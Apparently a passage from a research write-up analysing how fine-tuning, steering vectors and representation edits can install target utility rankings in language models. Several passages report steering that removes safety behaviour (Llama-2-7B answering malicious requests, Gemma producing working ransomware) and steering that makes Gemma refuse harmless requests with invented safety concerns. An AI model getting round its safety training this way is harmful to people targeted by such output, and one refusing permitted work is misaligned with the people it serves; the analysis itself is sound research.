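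For target utilities, that variation between inputs is useful because it can reorder outcomes. The rank-one edit in the table adds 0, 1.5 and 0.5 to the three utilities, an average of about 0.67. Adding 0.67 to every utility instead would keep the original order. Kunda and colleagues report that their vectors control behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods do. This is compatible with the example, because a shift shared by all inputs can be enough to change a behaviour. They also developed a way of merging LoRA updates that penalises variation between inputs. It makes the resulting vectors more accurate, but for a ranking it would penalise the differences that reorder outcomes.

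Training may also produce a nearly constant edit even when the method allows a more flexible one. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with rank-64 LoRA on several tasks, including choosing consistently between risky and safe options. They examined the vectors that a single-layer update added at 40 token positions, half of them in an unrelated passage. Almost all of these vectors lay along the same line.

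This alone doesn't show that the update was constant, since a rank-one edit also adds vectors along one line, varying only their length and sign. Better evidence is that fixed vectors could replace the updates. Wang and colleagues trained steering vectors directly, and these matched or beat LoRA on the tests for every task except one with a hidden trigger, where both did poorly. The researchers tested, for example, whether a model trained to take risks would describe itself as risk-seeking. These results cover only single traits, so they don't show that a constant vector could install a ranking.

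### Where the linear model fails

The toy model treats everything after the edit as linear, but the later layers of a real network are nonlinear. Adding a constant vector can therefore reorder outcomes if its effect on those layers depends on the rest of the activation.

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose the utility in the example is really

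U(o) = (first entry) + 0.5 × ReLU(second entry − 3)

None of the three outcomes has a second entry above 3, so the ReLU term is zero and the utilities are still 2, 1 and 0. Adding the constant vector (0, 3) to every activation makes the ReLU term half of the original second entry. The utilities become 2, 2.5 and 0.5, the same as after the rank-one edit.

The rank-one edit set which feature counts and by how much, whereas here the network already contained both settings and the vector only activated them. At half the strength, the utilities would be 2, 1.75 and 0, with x still first. An operator who knows only the vector can't predict either result.

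*Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) studies what a network can compute when its random weights stay fixed and training changes only its biases. A steering vector at one layer is a much more restricted case, because it supplies one bias vector rather than a separate bias for every unit in the network.

In current language models, the MLP usually multiplies two signals computed from the same activation, one of which acts as a gate. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* derives the effect of a small change to the activation before such an MLP. This effect depends on the original activation, so adding the same vector can affect different outcomes differently.

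Adding a constant vector can also change a ranking through attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes a query, compares it with the keys of earlier tokens and takes more information from those that match. Adding the vector at the last token changes that token's query by a constant, but the effect on each match depends on the key, so the last token can draw more on one option than on the other.

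Wang and colleagues trained one vector to make Gemma choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe options otherwise. They added it at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. Accuracy was close to 100% on new examples of the same type. When they replaced the last token's queries in every layer with those from the unedited model, the trigger stopped working. They regard this as preliminary evidence that the vector acts through attention. The training examples specified the behaviour but not how the vector would produce it.

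Non-linearity also means that two edits of the same rank can reach different rankings if they act in different places. In an example adapted from *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, a layer computes an outcome's utility by adding its input to the ReLU of that input. Three outcomes with inputs of −2, −1 and 1 therefore have utilities of −2, −1 and 2. Rescaling the ReLU's output, as fine-tuning its outgoing weights would, can move the third outcome anywhere in the ranking but cannot swap the first two, because the ReLU is zero for both. Rescaling the layer's whole output, as an activation edit would, can reverse the ranking but cannot put the third outcome between the other two.

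How well the linear approximation works in practice depends on the model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used a linear formula to predict how strongly 14 steering directions would change a model's behaviour. Across six combinations of concept and model, the predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00. In Gemma, however, the predictions were consistently too low, even where they followed the pattern of the measured effects. The study tested concepts such as truthfulness, for which knowing the most effective direction may be enough. For target utilities, the size of the effect on each outcome also matters, so an operator who uses a constant vector has to remeasure the whole ranking afterwards.

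## Supervised fine-tuning on the target's preferences

Fine-tuning can move each outcome up or down the ranking separately, so the main limit is usually the training data. The model can only learn what the examples show about the target. The most direct attempt to give a model a broad utility function this way is the citizen-assembly experiment, in which Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the votes of simulated Americans.

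### Where the target came from

Mazeika and colleagues built each simulated citizen from a record in the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey, which gave the citizen's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state of residence. They randomly made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, played the citizens one at a time and chose between the two outcomes in a question. With six votes per question, a 4–2 result for outcome x gave it a target probability of 0.67.

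These citizens only voted, without first hearing evidence and arguing as real citizen assemblies do, so the procedure is closer to an opinion poll with six respondents per question.

The prompts also affected the target by telling Democrats not to assume far-left views and Republicans not to assume moderate ones. This may have been meant to offset a left lean in the model playing them, but it also moves the midpoint between the parties to the right. Party was assigned at random, so a citizen's state and occupation didn't predict it. The target utilities are those of Llama-3.3-70B playing Americans under these instructions, and the experiment didn't compare them with the choices of real people.

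### How the loss pulls the model towards the target

For one question, let p be the target probability of answering "A", and let P(A) and P(B) be the probabilities that the model gives to the two answer tokens. The training loss is the cross-entropy

loss = −p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B)

If the model gives all its probability to these two tokens, P(B) is 1 − P(A), and the slope of the loss with respect to P(A) is

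−p/P(A) + (1 − p)/(1 − P(A))

This is zero only when P(A) = p. With a 4–2 vote for A, the loss is 0.69 at P(A) = 0.5, falls to a minimum of 0.64 at 0.67, and rises to 0.84 at 0.9 and 1.54 at 0.99. Training on the majority answer alone would set p to 1 and keep pushing the model towards certainty. Training on the vote shares also teaches the model how strong each preference should be.

Probability on any other token raises the loss, so training also teaches the model to answer in the required format. This matters for Llama-3.1-8B, which put about 10% of its probability outside "A" and "B" when Buchanan and Foster gave it portfolio questions.

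To compute the penalty on changed activations, Mazeika and colleagues ran text from Magpie-Pro, a general instruction-following dataset, through both the original model and the one in training. They summed the squared distances between the two models' activations over all layers and added the result to the loss. They also froze the final matrix, which turns activations into logits, so the model's predictions for a piece of text can't change unless its activations do.

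The penalty may also have kept the new preferences from spreading to the model's open answers. An open question about which painting to save from a fire looks more like the Magpie-Pro text than like an A/B question, so the penalty could have kept the open answers close to the original model's while the A/B answers changed. This conjecture would explain why the model's open answers matched its own utilities less often after training (30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%), since the fitted utilities would have changed while the open answers stayed mostly the same.

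### How good is 90.6%?

Mazeika and colleagues trained the model on 10,196 questions for two epochs and tested it on another 2,550. With that many test questions, the final 90.6% agreement has a sampling error of about one percentage point either way, so the improvement from 73.2% is too large to be sampling error. It is harder to say how close the model came to the best possible score.

The noise in six-vote targets lowers that best score by an amount that depends on how divided the citizens are. The table extends the earlier 60–40 example to other levels of support for x:

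| Citizens who favour x | Majority for x | Tie | Majority for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| 70% | 74% | 19% | 7% |
| 80% | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 90% | 98% | 1% | 0.1% |

On a test with equal numbers of questions from each row and no ties, a model that always picked the option most citizens favour would score about 92%, so 90.6% would be close to the highest possible score. If the citizens were nearly unanimous on most questions, the highest possible score would be close to 100%, and the model really would fall short. Mazeika and colleagues don't report the spread of the votes or explain how they scored ties.

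This noise does less harm in training than in testing. The loss is linear in p, so its average over many random draws of six citizens equals the loss at the population's true vote share. As long as the model doesn't memorise individual votes, the errors tend to cancel. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions, with about 330 votes in total.

### Does the new ranking generalise?

Those 330 votes also make the test fairly easy, because the test pairs mostly recombined familiar outcomes. A list of 373 numbers, one per outcome, could be fitted to the training votes without a language model. If a typical question divides the citizens 80 to 20, 330 votes determine an outcome's utility with a standard error of roughly 0.14 in log-odds, about a tenth of the 1.39 log-odds of an 80–20 preference. The list would therefore predict most test questions correctly, although it couldn't predict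 preferences about a new outcome. The experiment has no such baseline, so the 90.6% doesn't show that the model learned more than the list would contain.

Mazeika and colleagues base their claim that the fine-tuning generalises partly on political preferences. They fitted utilities over 150 US policy proposals for several language models and for politicians simulated by Llama-3.3-70B, then plotted them all on the two axes that captured the most variation. Most models sat in a tight cluster on the left, and the fine-tuned model showed visibly less political bias, though they give no number for the change.

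This is suggestive, but the same Llama-3.3-70B played both the citizens and the politicians, so any mistake it makes about American politics would affect both the target and the plot. It is also unclear what kind of change the plot shows, because a model could move towards the middle either by acquiring a real mixture of left and right preferences or by becoming indifferent on partisan questions. If every Democrat supports a policy and every Republican opposes it, the vote depends only on which citizens were drawn, and the loss is lowest when the model is indifferent.

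In describing the training data, Mazeika and colleagues also do not say whether any of the 150 policies were among the 373 outcomes. If any were, the political result tests the model on material it saw in training. They do not report the fine-tuned model's exchange rates between lives either, although unequal exchange rates were among their main reasons for wanting to change its utilities.

### Targets written as formulas

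A target written as a formula avoids the noise in the votes. Buchanan and Foster used V = μ − β(μ² + σ²), where μ is a portfolio's expected return in percent, σ is its standard deviation and β sets how strongly the model should avoid risk. The target logit gap between two portfolios is κ times the difference in V, so κ sets how decisive the model should be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA to match these gaps, once for each of two values of β.

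| Model | Target β | Measured β | Measured κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 0.009 | 0.039 |
| Nearly risk-neutral | 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 1.001 |
| Moderately risk-averse | 0.0045 | 0.00456 | 0.719 |

The models came very close to their targets, though not quite as close as Buchanan and Foster report. They write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals of the measured values, but each target is more than three of their own standard errors (0.000003 and 0.000017) away. The misses hardly matter in practice, because for portfolios in the test range they change a choice probability by at most about one percentage point for the first target and 3.5 for the second.

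The change in κ is more striking. Given two portfolios with the same standard deviation, one returning 10% and the other 5%, the original model would pick the one with the higher return 54% of the time by the fitted formula, and the nearly risk-neutral model would pick it more than 99% of the time. So this training made the model far more decisive as well as changing its attitude to risk.

This is the best evidence that fine-tuning can install exact choice probabilities, but the task was narrow. Two numbers, return and risk, describe each portfolio completely, and the test portfolios lay within the ranges covered in training. There is no comparable formula for ranking things as different as kayaks, asteroid strikes and tax policies.

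Training on written reasoning produced models that matched their targets much less closely. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service to train two versions of GPT-4o on 400 worked examples each, each with its own target utility function for playing games. One version was to maximise its own expected payoff. The other was to weight that payoff equally with the payoff it would receive if the other player adopted the same strategy, a rule inspired by Kant's idea of acting only as one could want everyone to act.

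All the examples came from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. Each player can cooperate or defect. A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. Lu and colleagues then tested the models in this game and two others, and estimated three weights from their choices: envy (dislike of getting less than the other player), guilt (dislike of getting more) and the Kantian weight.

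| Weight | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested: target | Self-interested: result | Kantian: target | Kantian: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | 0.04 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Guilt | 0.61 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Kantian | 0.05 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

The Kantian version came close to its target for the Kantian weight but kept most of GPT-4o's guilt. In the self-interested version, guilt fell by almost two-thirds, but the Kantian weight moved away from its target. Lu and colleagues note that their estimates can't separate Kantian from self-interested motives well when a model expects others to play as it does. The small training set may also have contributed to these misses.

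The self-interested version always defected when moving second, which was correct, but it always cooperated when moving first, even when defecting was the better choice. In one game, cooperating was worth 27.5 points on average and defecting 50.3, based on the model's own stated expectations about the other player. Lu and colleagues suspect the cause was the training set, for which they had selected many games where cooperating first was the best move. The model seems to have learned the common answer along with, or instead of, the calculation behind it.

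Its self-interest also transferred poorly to the other games. In the trust game, a player who has received an investment can share the proceeds or keep everything. The model shared 55% of the time. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split, and both get almost nothing if the other player refuses it. The model never accepted the most unequal split, 85 to 15, although accepting would have paid it more.

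### Changes in preferences that nobody trained

A target specifies only some of a model's preferences, and fine-tuning can alter the others. Buchanan and Foster found a clear case of this when they tested the effect of adding a plainly worse third portfolio, which shouldn't change a model's odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. On their index, where 1 means no effect, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.92 before training.

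The earlier training objective, which focused on the two-option logit gaps, installed both values of β accurately, but the index fell to 0.36 for the nearly risk-neutral model and 0.59 for the risk-averse one. A developer who tested only two-option questions would have missed this drop. Adding loss terms for three-option menus and other consistency requirements raised the scores to 0.95 and 0.80, though the risk-averse model's score was still below its starting value. That model also became slightly less consistent in its rankings, with 5 of 120 tested triples forming a cycle.

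Stronger target preferences also lowered the index. With β held at 0.0001, the index fell from 0.95 at a target κ of 1 to 0.86 at 2 and 0.50 at 4. Training a model to be very decisive may therefore make its choices more sensitive to irrelevant options.

Lu and colleagues also tested their models on a question less like the training task, about two types of self-driving car. One type would always protect its passengers, while the other would save as many lives as possible, even at the passengers' expense. The prompt told the model to imagine riding with either a family member or a coworker and to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to buy each car. A self-interested buyer should prefer the protective car, but the self-interested model rated it at 0 with a family member and about 1 with a coworker, down from 14 and 21 before training.

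Training lowered the model's rating for the life-saving car from 66 to 20 with a family member aboard but raised it from 71 to 88 with a coworker. Lu and colleagues interpret the low rating with family as self-interest responding to higher personal stakes. But the target utility function counts only the model's own payoff, and the model was a passenger in both cases, so the function can't explain why the ratings for family and coworkers differ.

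Lu and colleagues also report some welcome side effects: much better resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and better scores on a test of social bias, with little change in factual accuracy. Still, nobody specified these changes, since the training examples were all about a prisoner's dilemma.

Fine-tuning can shift a model's values even when the developer has no target for them. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked how models' stances on contested topics changed during ordinary training. Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning, and different datasets produced different value profiles. When Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of taking a neutral stance shifted by 0.38. Scores on standard capability benchmarks did not decline, so a developer who checked only those would have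 missed the shift.

The same study then applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. On UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset of such pairs, this and two related methods barely changed the models' stances. That doesn't rule out direct preference optimisation for installing target utilities, because UltraFeedback wasn't built to teach a particular ranking. A fair test would use pairs whose answers favour different outcomes, with the answer that matches the target's preference labelled as better.

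## Steering vectors added at inference time

Steering a model toward a trait such as power-seeking mostly involves finding a good direction and strength, usually from a few hundred examples. Steering it toward target utilities is harder because the vector has to increase the model's preference for some outcomes and decrease it for others.

### Computing a vector from examples

A common way to compute the vector is contrastive activation addition. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this method before proposing a replacement. The operator writes multiple-choice questions and runs the model on each one twice, first with the letter of the answer that shows the target behaviour added at the end, then with the letter of the opposite answer. For each question, the operator takes the difference between the activations at the two letters, using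 the same layer for both. The steering vector is the average of these differences.

For target utilities, the operator could use forced-choice questions and treat the outcome with the higher target utility as the target answer. That outcome should be option A in half of the questions, because if it were always A, the average would mostly reflect the difference between having read "A" and having read "B".

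The operator could also fit a probe that predicts utilities from activations and use its weights as the vector. These weights can differ a good deal from the difference of means, because a probe also uses entries that only help it cancel noise. Suppose that the activations for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes differ by 1 on average in the first entry and not at all in the second. Within each group, both entries have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The difference of means is (1, 0), but the best linear probe is proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting part of the second entry removes noise from the first. Given one outcome from each group, this probe scores the high-ranked one higher 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the first entry alone. But when used as a steering vector, it also lowers the second entry, which has the same average in both groups.

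*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared directions for probing and steering truthfulness and sentiment in three open models. The directions were given by (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the within-group covariance and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives something close to the best probe, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. For a fair comparison, the paper scaled each direction to disturb the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. The best probe for truthfulness shifted the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well.

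The operator then tries several layers, token positions and strengths on held-out questions. Cao and colleagues added their vectors at every token position, in layer 15 of Llama-2-7B and layer 13 of Mistral-7B. Operators often express strength as a fraction of the typical length of an activation, because raw sizes are hard to compare across models. For example, the average variance of an entry within a group was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. The operator needs new questions for the final test, because the held-out ones were used to choose the settings.

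### Training a vector on pairs of answers

Contrastive activation addition relies on the activation at an answer letter representing the behaviour the answer describes, but Cao and colleagues found cases where it doesn't. In one, they asked Llama-2-7B whether to claim a buried gold deposit secretly or report it. When they appended the letter for claiming it and added a wealth-seeking vector computed from such activations, the model went on to recommend honesty.

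Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimisation, trains the vector by gradient descent while the weights stay frozen. The training data are questions without answer options, each with one full response that shows the target behaviour and one that shows the opposite. For each question, the loss is

loss = −log σ(dβ(G_T − G_O))

Here G_T is how much the steering raises the log-probability of the target response, G_O is the same quantity for the opposite response, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how far the steered model moves from the original. The sign d is chosen at random as +1 or −1. When d is +1, training adds the vector, and the loss falls as the target response becomes more likely relative to the opposite one. When d is −1, training subtracts the vector, and the loss falls as the opposite response becomes relatively more likely, so the same vector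 has to work in both directions.

Training starts with a vector of zeros, which gives a loss of 0.69. If adding the vector raises the log-probability of the target response by 6 and lowers that of the opposite response by 4, the loss drops to 0.31. Doubling both changes lowers it to 0.13. Because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two changes widens, training pushes the model towards one response rather than towards a chosen probability of giving it, such as 0.67.

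Trained vectors clearly outperformed computed ones on Llama-2-7B. The trained vector raised the share of malicious requests that the model answered from 0% to 73%, while two vectors computed from activation differences left it at 0%. GPT-4 rated the model's power-seeking at 1.67 on a scale from 1 to 4 without steering, 2.38 with the power-seeking vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. Adding a wealth-seeking vector as well raised the score to 2.67. Cao and colleagues present this as synergy, but it would be a problem for a developer who trained one vector for each group of outcomes, because each vector could also change how the model ranks the other groups.

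### Adding the vector to one option and subtracting it from the other

All of those targets were traits. The best evidence about preferences comes from the study that Gilg and colleagues released in May 2026, which derived a vector from Gemma-3-27B's own choices between tasks. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary chatbot requests, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts that set values against each other. The preference vector, as they call it, consists of the weights of the probe that predicted Gemma's utilities. They fitted the probe by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, to the activation at the token that closes the user's message.

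A probe like this might only recognise topics that Gemma tends to favour, so Gilg and colleagues fitted a second one to the output of a separate text-embedding model. It predicted the utilities less well. They also added sentences such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt. On tasks about the subject of the added sentence, changes in the probe's score correlated with changes in Gemma's choices at about 0.95.

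In the steering test, Gemma chose between two tasks. At layer 23, the preference vector was added to the activations of every token in one task and subtracted from those in the other. Each of 150 pairs was run in both orders and steered in both directions. At a strength of 6% of the average activation length, Gemma chose the favoured task about 99% of the time. With the signs reversed, it chose that task about 1% of the time. The effect was similarly large when one task was harmful and the other benign, and a random vector of the same size had no effect.

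Gilg and colleagues chose layer 23 using an earlier set of 50 pairs, two of which were also among the 150, and they set the 6% limit after looking at the main results. The exact percentages therefore overstate the effect a little, but these choices can hardly explain a swing from 1% to 99%.

Steering only one of the two tasks had roughly half the effect. When both tasks were benign, subtracting the vector from one could make Gemma never choose it, but adding the vector did little. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already values most benign tasks about as highly as it can. Their results with an evil persona, which ranks benign tasks lower, fit this explanation. Adding the vector to a benign task raised the persona's chance of choosing it to more than 70%.

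Steering worked mainly in layers 17 to 26 of Gemma's 62 and was strongest at layer 23, but the probe predicted utilities best at layer 32. Choosing the layer by the probe's accuracy would have made steering much weaker.

The same vector also worked when a prompt gave Gemma another character. Gilg and colleagues tried six: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI that believes it is conscious, and the evil persona. On average, steering both tasks moved the chance of choosing the favoured one from about 5% to about 95%. Steering could even make the evil persona choose a helpful task over a harmful one. It can therefore override a ranking set by the prompt, at least when the operator knows which option to push.

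### Who decides which option should win

In these experiments the researchers chose which task to favour and used the vector to steer Gemma towards it. To make Gemma follow target utilities, an operator would need a program or person outside the model to make that choice for each question.

Suppose the model's log-odds of choosing x over y are 1 and the target log-odds are −1. The controller has to shift the log-odds by −2. For another pair, the model's log-odds might be −0.5 and the target 2, so the required shift is +2.5. To set the sign and strength of each shift, the controller needs the target utilities, the model's current utilities and information about which tokens describe each option. But a controller that has the target utilities could answer the forced-choice question without the model, so near-perfect control of choices in this setup doesn't mean that the target utilities are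 in the model.

A simpler controller could assign a strength to each outcome instead of each pair. Whenever an outcome appeared in a prompt, it would add the preference vector at that outcome's tokens, scaled by the outcome's target utility minus its current one. It would need only 500 strengths for 500 outcomes and wouldn't have to identify which two the user was comparing. No known study has tested this. Results from steering one task suggest that lowering an outcome's utility would work better than raising the utility of one the model already ranks highly. The controller would have no strength for a new outcome, and it couldn't act on an option that the model introduced until the model had written it. Computing the strength from the activation would avoid having to look it up for each outcome, but the edit would then no longer be a fixed vector and would have the same form as a rank-one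 edit.

A probe can do a small part of the controller's job by deciding when to steer. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, a vector made models more likely to admit that they didn't know the answer to a factual question. Applying it to every question turned 7% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers into abstentions. Applying it only to questions that a probe flagged cut this to 2% and kept 65% of the gain in abstentions on the wrong answers the model was least sure of. This method met the study's preset standard in only one of three models. More importantly for utilities, such a probe relies on information that the model already represents, so somebody still has to supply a ranking that differs from the model's own.

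### What a single vector can do everywhere

The operator can add the same vector to every token, which requires no controller. This shift cancels out in a linear read-out, so any change in the ranking must come from the network's non-linear parts. In practice, the vector tends to change the model's general stance.

Gilg and colleagues also steered Gemma with a preference vector, applied to all tokens at layer 25. Subtracting it at a strength of 5% made Gemma refuse harmless requests, citing invented safety concerns. Adding it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and some of the answers contained working ransomware. Gemma also sometimes turned down tasks as beneath it and rated its own willingness at 12 out of 10. A developer who only wanted to change how the model ranks particular outcomes would not want these side effects.

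The effect also depended on the persona. With the evil persona, adding the vector at 3% strength raised a judge's rating of how evil the answers were from 3.14 to 4.9. Without a persona prompt, the rating stayed at the bottom of the scale at every strength. The vector seems to have amplified whichever stance the prompt set instead of adding a fixed ranking.

*Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It steered Qwen3-4B's preferences between word orders, such as "men and women" and "women and men", in several languages. The vector mostly changed how strongly the model favoured the order it already preferred, and strong steering in one direction brought many of the choices closer to indifference. These preferences were about wording rather than outcomes, but if utilities behaved similarly, a global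 vector would change how decisive the model is while leaving most of its ranking in place.

That could still be useful for a target with one adjustable number, such as the attitude to risk that Buchanan and Foster installed by fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues have already trained vectors that make a model take more risks. A target that raises some countries and lowers others, while keeping 400 unrelated outcomes where they are, is much harder to achieve with one constant vector.

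### Training a vector on the target's probabilities

A developer could train a steering vector on exactly the same data as supervised fine-tuning. They would freeze the model, start with a vector of zeros and add it at a chosen layer for every forced-choice question. Gradient descent would then change only the vector, using the same cross-entropy loss. The vector has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, so the training set from the citizen-assembly experiment would provide about 2.5 questions per number. Unlike bi-directional preference optimisation, the cross-entropy loss doesn't push every choice towards certainty.

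The loss can fall even if the ranking hasn't changed. Suppose the model already prefers x to y with the target log-odds of 1 but has a bias of 2 towards the letter A. Its loss, averaged over both orders, is 0.95. A vector that only removes the letter bias lowers this to 0.58, the lowest possible value, without changing the preference. The experiment therefore needs a baseline that trains only a constant added to the logit gap between "A" and "B". Only an improvement beyond that baseline would be evidence that the vector had changed preferences.

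No known study has trained a steering vector on soft labels for a broad set of utilities. The closest method comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from outputs that seem unrelated to that trait. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) freezes the student's weights, trains one vector in the residual stream, and compares training on the teacher's sampled tokens with training on its full probability distributions. Using full distributions removes the error from representing each one by a single sampled token. But the trait was a single preferred answer, such as "cat", and the teacher's distributions covered ordinary text rather than choices between outcomes.

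*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also trained vectors starting from zero with the model's weights frozen, but used the ordinary next-token loss. It found that even the average gradient, which is the direction of the first training step, could serve as a steering vector. This direction shifted Gemma's animal preferences moderately but consistently, and had smaller effects in Llama.

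Kunda and colleagues use soft targets to merge several edits with adjustable strengths. For intermediate strengths, they set the target by interpolating between the log-probabilities of the unedited model and those of the model with each edit at full strength. If the unedited model answers "A" with probability 0.50 and the fully edited one with 0.95, the target at half strength is 0.81. They then use gradient descent across all layers at once to match these distributions. A developer could make a fairly small change to the method and use the votes of a citizen assembly as targets, though it is unclear whether a constant vector could match those votes.

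### How steering goes wrong

Steering too strongly damages the model's answers before it gives the operator any more control. Xu and colleagues found that the log-odds of the target behaviour at first rise almost in proportion to strength, but then the effect decays. They attribute this to large vectors moving activations outside the range in which later layers work normally. The safe range of strengths also depends on which tokens and layer are steered. When Gilg and colleagues steered only the tokens of the two tasks, about 90% of Gemma's answers were still coherent at a strength of 10%. When they steered all tokens two layers later, 97% were incoherent at the same strength.

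Trying more layers won't always help either. Gilg and colleagues ran a pilot with ten pairs of tasks on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, testing six layers. At a strength of 5%, the largest swing was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Raising the strength as far as 200% produced no clear trend. They suspect the cause is Qwen's mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the network's units. Their use of a probe's direction may also have contributed, since a good probe can be a poor steering vector. But in the comparison of truthfulness directions, using a probe's direction reduced the effect by at most a factor of about five, and here the effect is about fifteen times smaller than in Gemma.

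Letter and position biases can enter the vector itself. In another experiment with Gemma, Gilg and colleagues copied the activation at the end of the user's message into the same question with its two tasks in reverse order. This changed the choice in about 84% of cases. When they replaced both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones, the copied activation still changed the choice in about 31% of cases. Part of the activation evidently represented a position, such as "the second task", regardless of the task there. A vector computed at that token may include the same signal.

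The most awkward failure for target utilities is a vector that works on average but has the opposite effect on some prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this with contrastive activation addition on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable where the activation differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions. For example, if half of the differences are (3, 1) and the other half are (−1, 1), their average is (1, 1), which moves the first entry the wrong way for the second half. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, so rewording the examples probably won't fix an unreliable vector.

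Braun's measure takes little compute and can be calculated before any steering. A target that ranks kayaks, deaths and tax policies would probably score badly, because the differences between such varied outcomes are unlikely to point the same way. The operator can also test a finished vector directly. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) had models choose between two words, one for each end of a steering direction, and compared their choices with and without the vector. Most vectors moved the choice as intended, but some did not.

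Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, attribute the problem partly to adding the same numbers to every input and partly to moving helpful and harmful entries together. In one attention head of Llama-2-7B, steering a single entry raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 70.5% to 74.5%, slightly above the 73.7% from steering the whole head. This was the best of 32 entries they tried, so some of its lead may be luck. Their own method selects a few entries and multiplies each by a factor.

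Multiplying entries of the activations can reorder outcomes in cases where adding a constant can't. The earlier activations for x, y and z were (2, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 1). With a read-out of (1, 0.2), their utilities are 2, 1.6 and 0.2. Doubling the second entry of each activation changes the utilities to 2, 2.2 and 0.4, so y overtakes x. With the original read-out of (1, 0), the same doubling would leave the utilities unchanged, because multiplying an entry can affect the ranking only by strengthening or weakening a feature that the model already uses to rank outcomes.

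## Representation fine-tuning and rank-one weight edits

Unlike a fixed steering vector, representation fine-tuning and rank-one weight edits change an activation by an amount that depends on that activation, so a single edit can raise the utility of some outcomes and lower that of others without a controller. The two methods can change an activation in much the same way, but they differ in which tokens they act on and in how the developer finds their parameters.

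### How LoReFT overwrites part of an activation

LoReFT, the main method in *ReFT*, replaces an activation h with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The number of rows in R is the edit's rank. The rows are unit vectors at right angles to each other, so Rh gives the activation's current values along those directions. Wh + b computes new values from the same activation, where W is a small trained matrix, not one of the model's own. The bracket is the new values minus the old ones, and Rᵀ converts that difference into a vector with the same dimension as the activation. LoReFT therefore replaces the activation's values along a few directions and leaves the rest unchanged.

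The LoReFT formula comes from a test for what a direction represents. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies the values along certain directions from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as expected. If those directions represent utility, copying the values for a horse into a run about a kayak should make the model rank the kayak where it would rank the horse. LoReFT replaces the copied values with learned ones.

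Training adjusts only R, W and b, using the ordinary loss on example answers. The model's weights stay frozen because *ReFT* starts from the idea that activations already encode rich information about meaning, so editing them may work better than changing the weights. This method also trains 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, and the operator can restore the original model by turning off the function.

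At rank one, R is a single direction r, W is a single row w, and b is a single number. The formula becomes

h + r((w − r)·h) + br

The middle term is a rank-one linear edit with column vector r and row vector w − r. The last term is a constant, in effect a small steering vector along r. In the earlier toy model, the activations for x, y and z were (2, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 1), and the utility was the first entry. Setting r = (1, 0), w = (1, 0.5) and b = 0 adds half of the second entry to the first, the same edit that moved y above x in that model. Changing b would only shift all three utilities by the same amount.

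*ReFT* also describes a variant, DiReFT, that drops the right-angle requirement and the subtraction of the old values. It trains faster but does slightly worse on commonsense reasoning. At rank one the two versions can make the same edits, so any difference in results would have to come from training.

### Which tokens the edit acts on

The developer applies LoReFT at chosen layers to a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt, so the extra computation doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. The edited tokens in a layer can all share one function, or each can have its own. The developer tunes these choices on held-out data.

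In a forced-choice question, the outcomes usually have instructions before and after them, so an edit to the last few tokens would act on activations that already combine the two options. Those activations seem to contain the necessary information, since Gilg and colleagues could usually change Gemma's choice by replacing the activation at the end of the message. But the edit would have to detect something like "option A affects more people than option B" and push towards the letter A, which is harder than adjusting one outcome at a time. Editing the outcomes' own tokens would be closer to the toy model, but the operator would need to locate them in every prompt.

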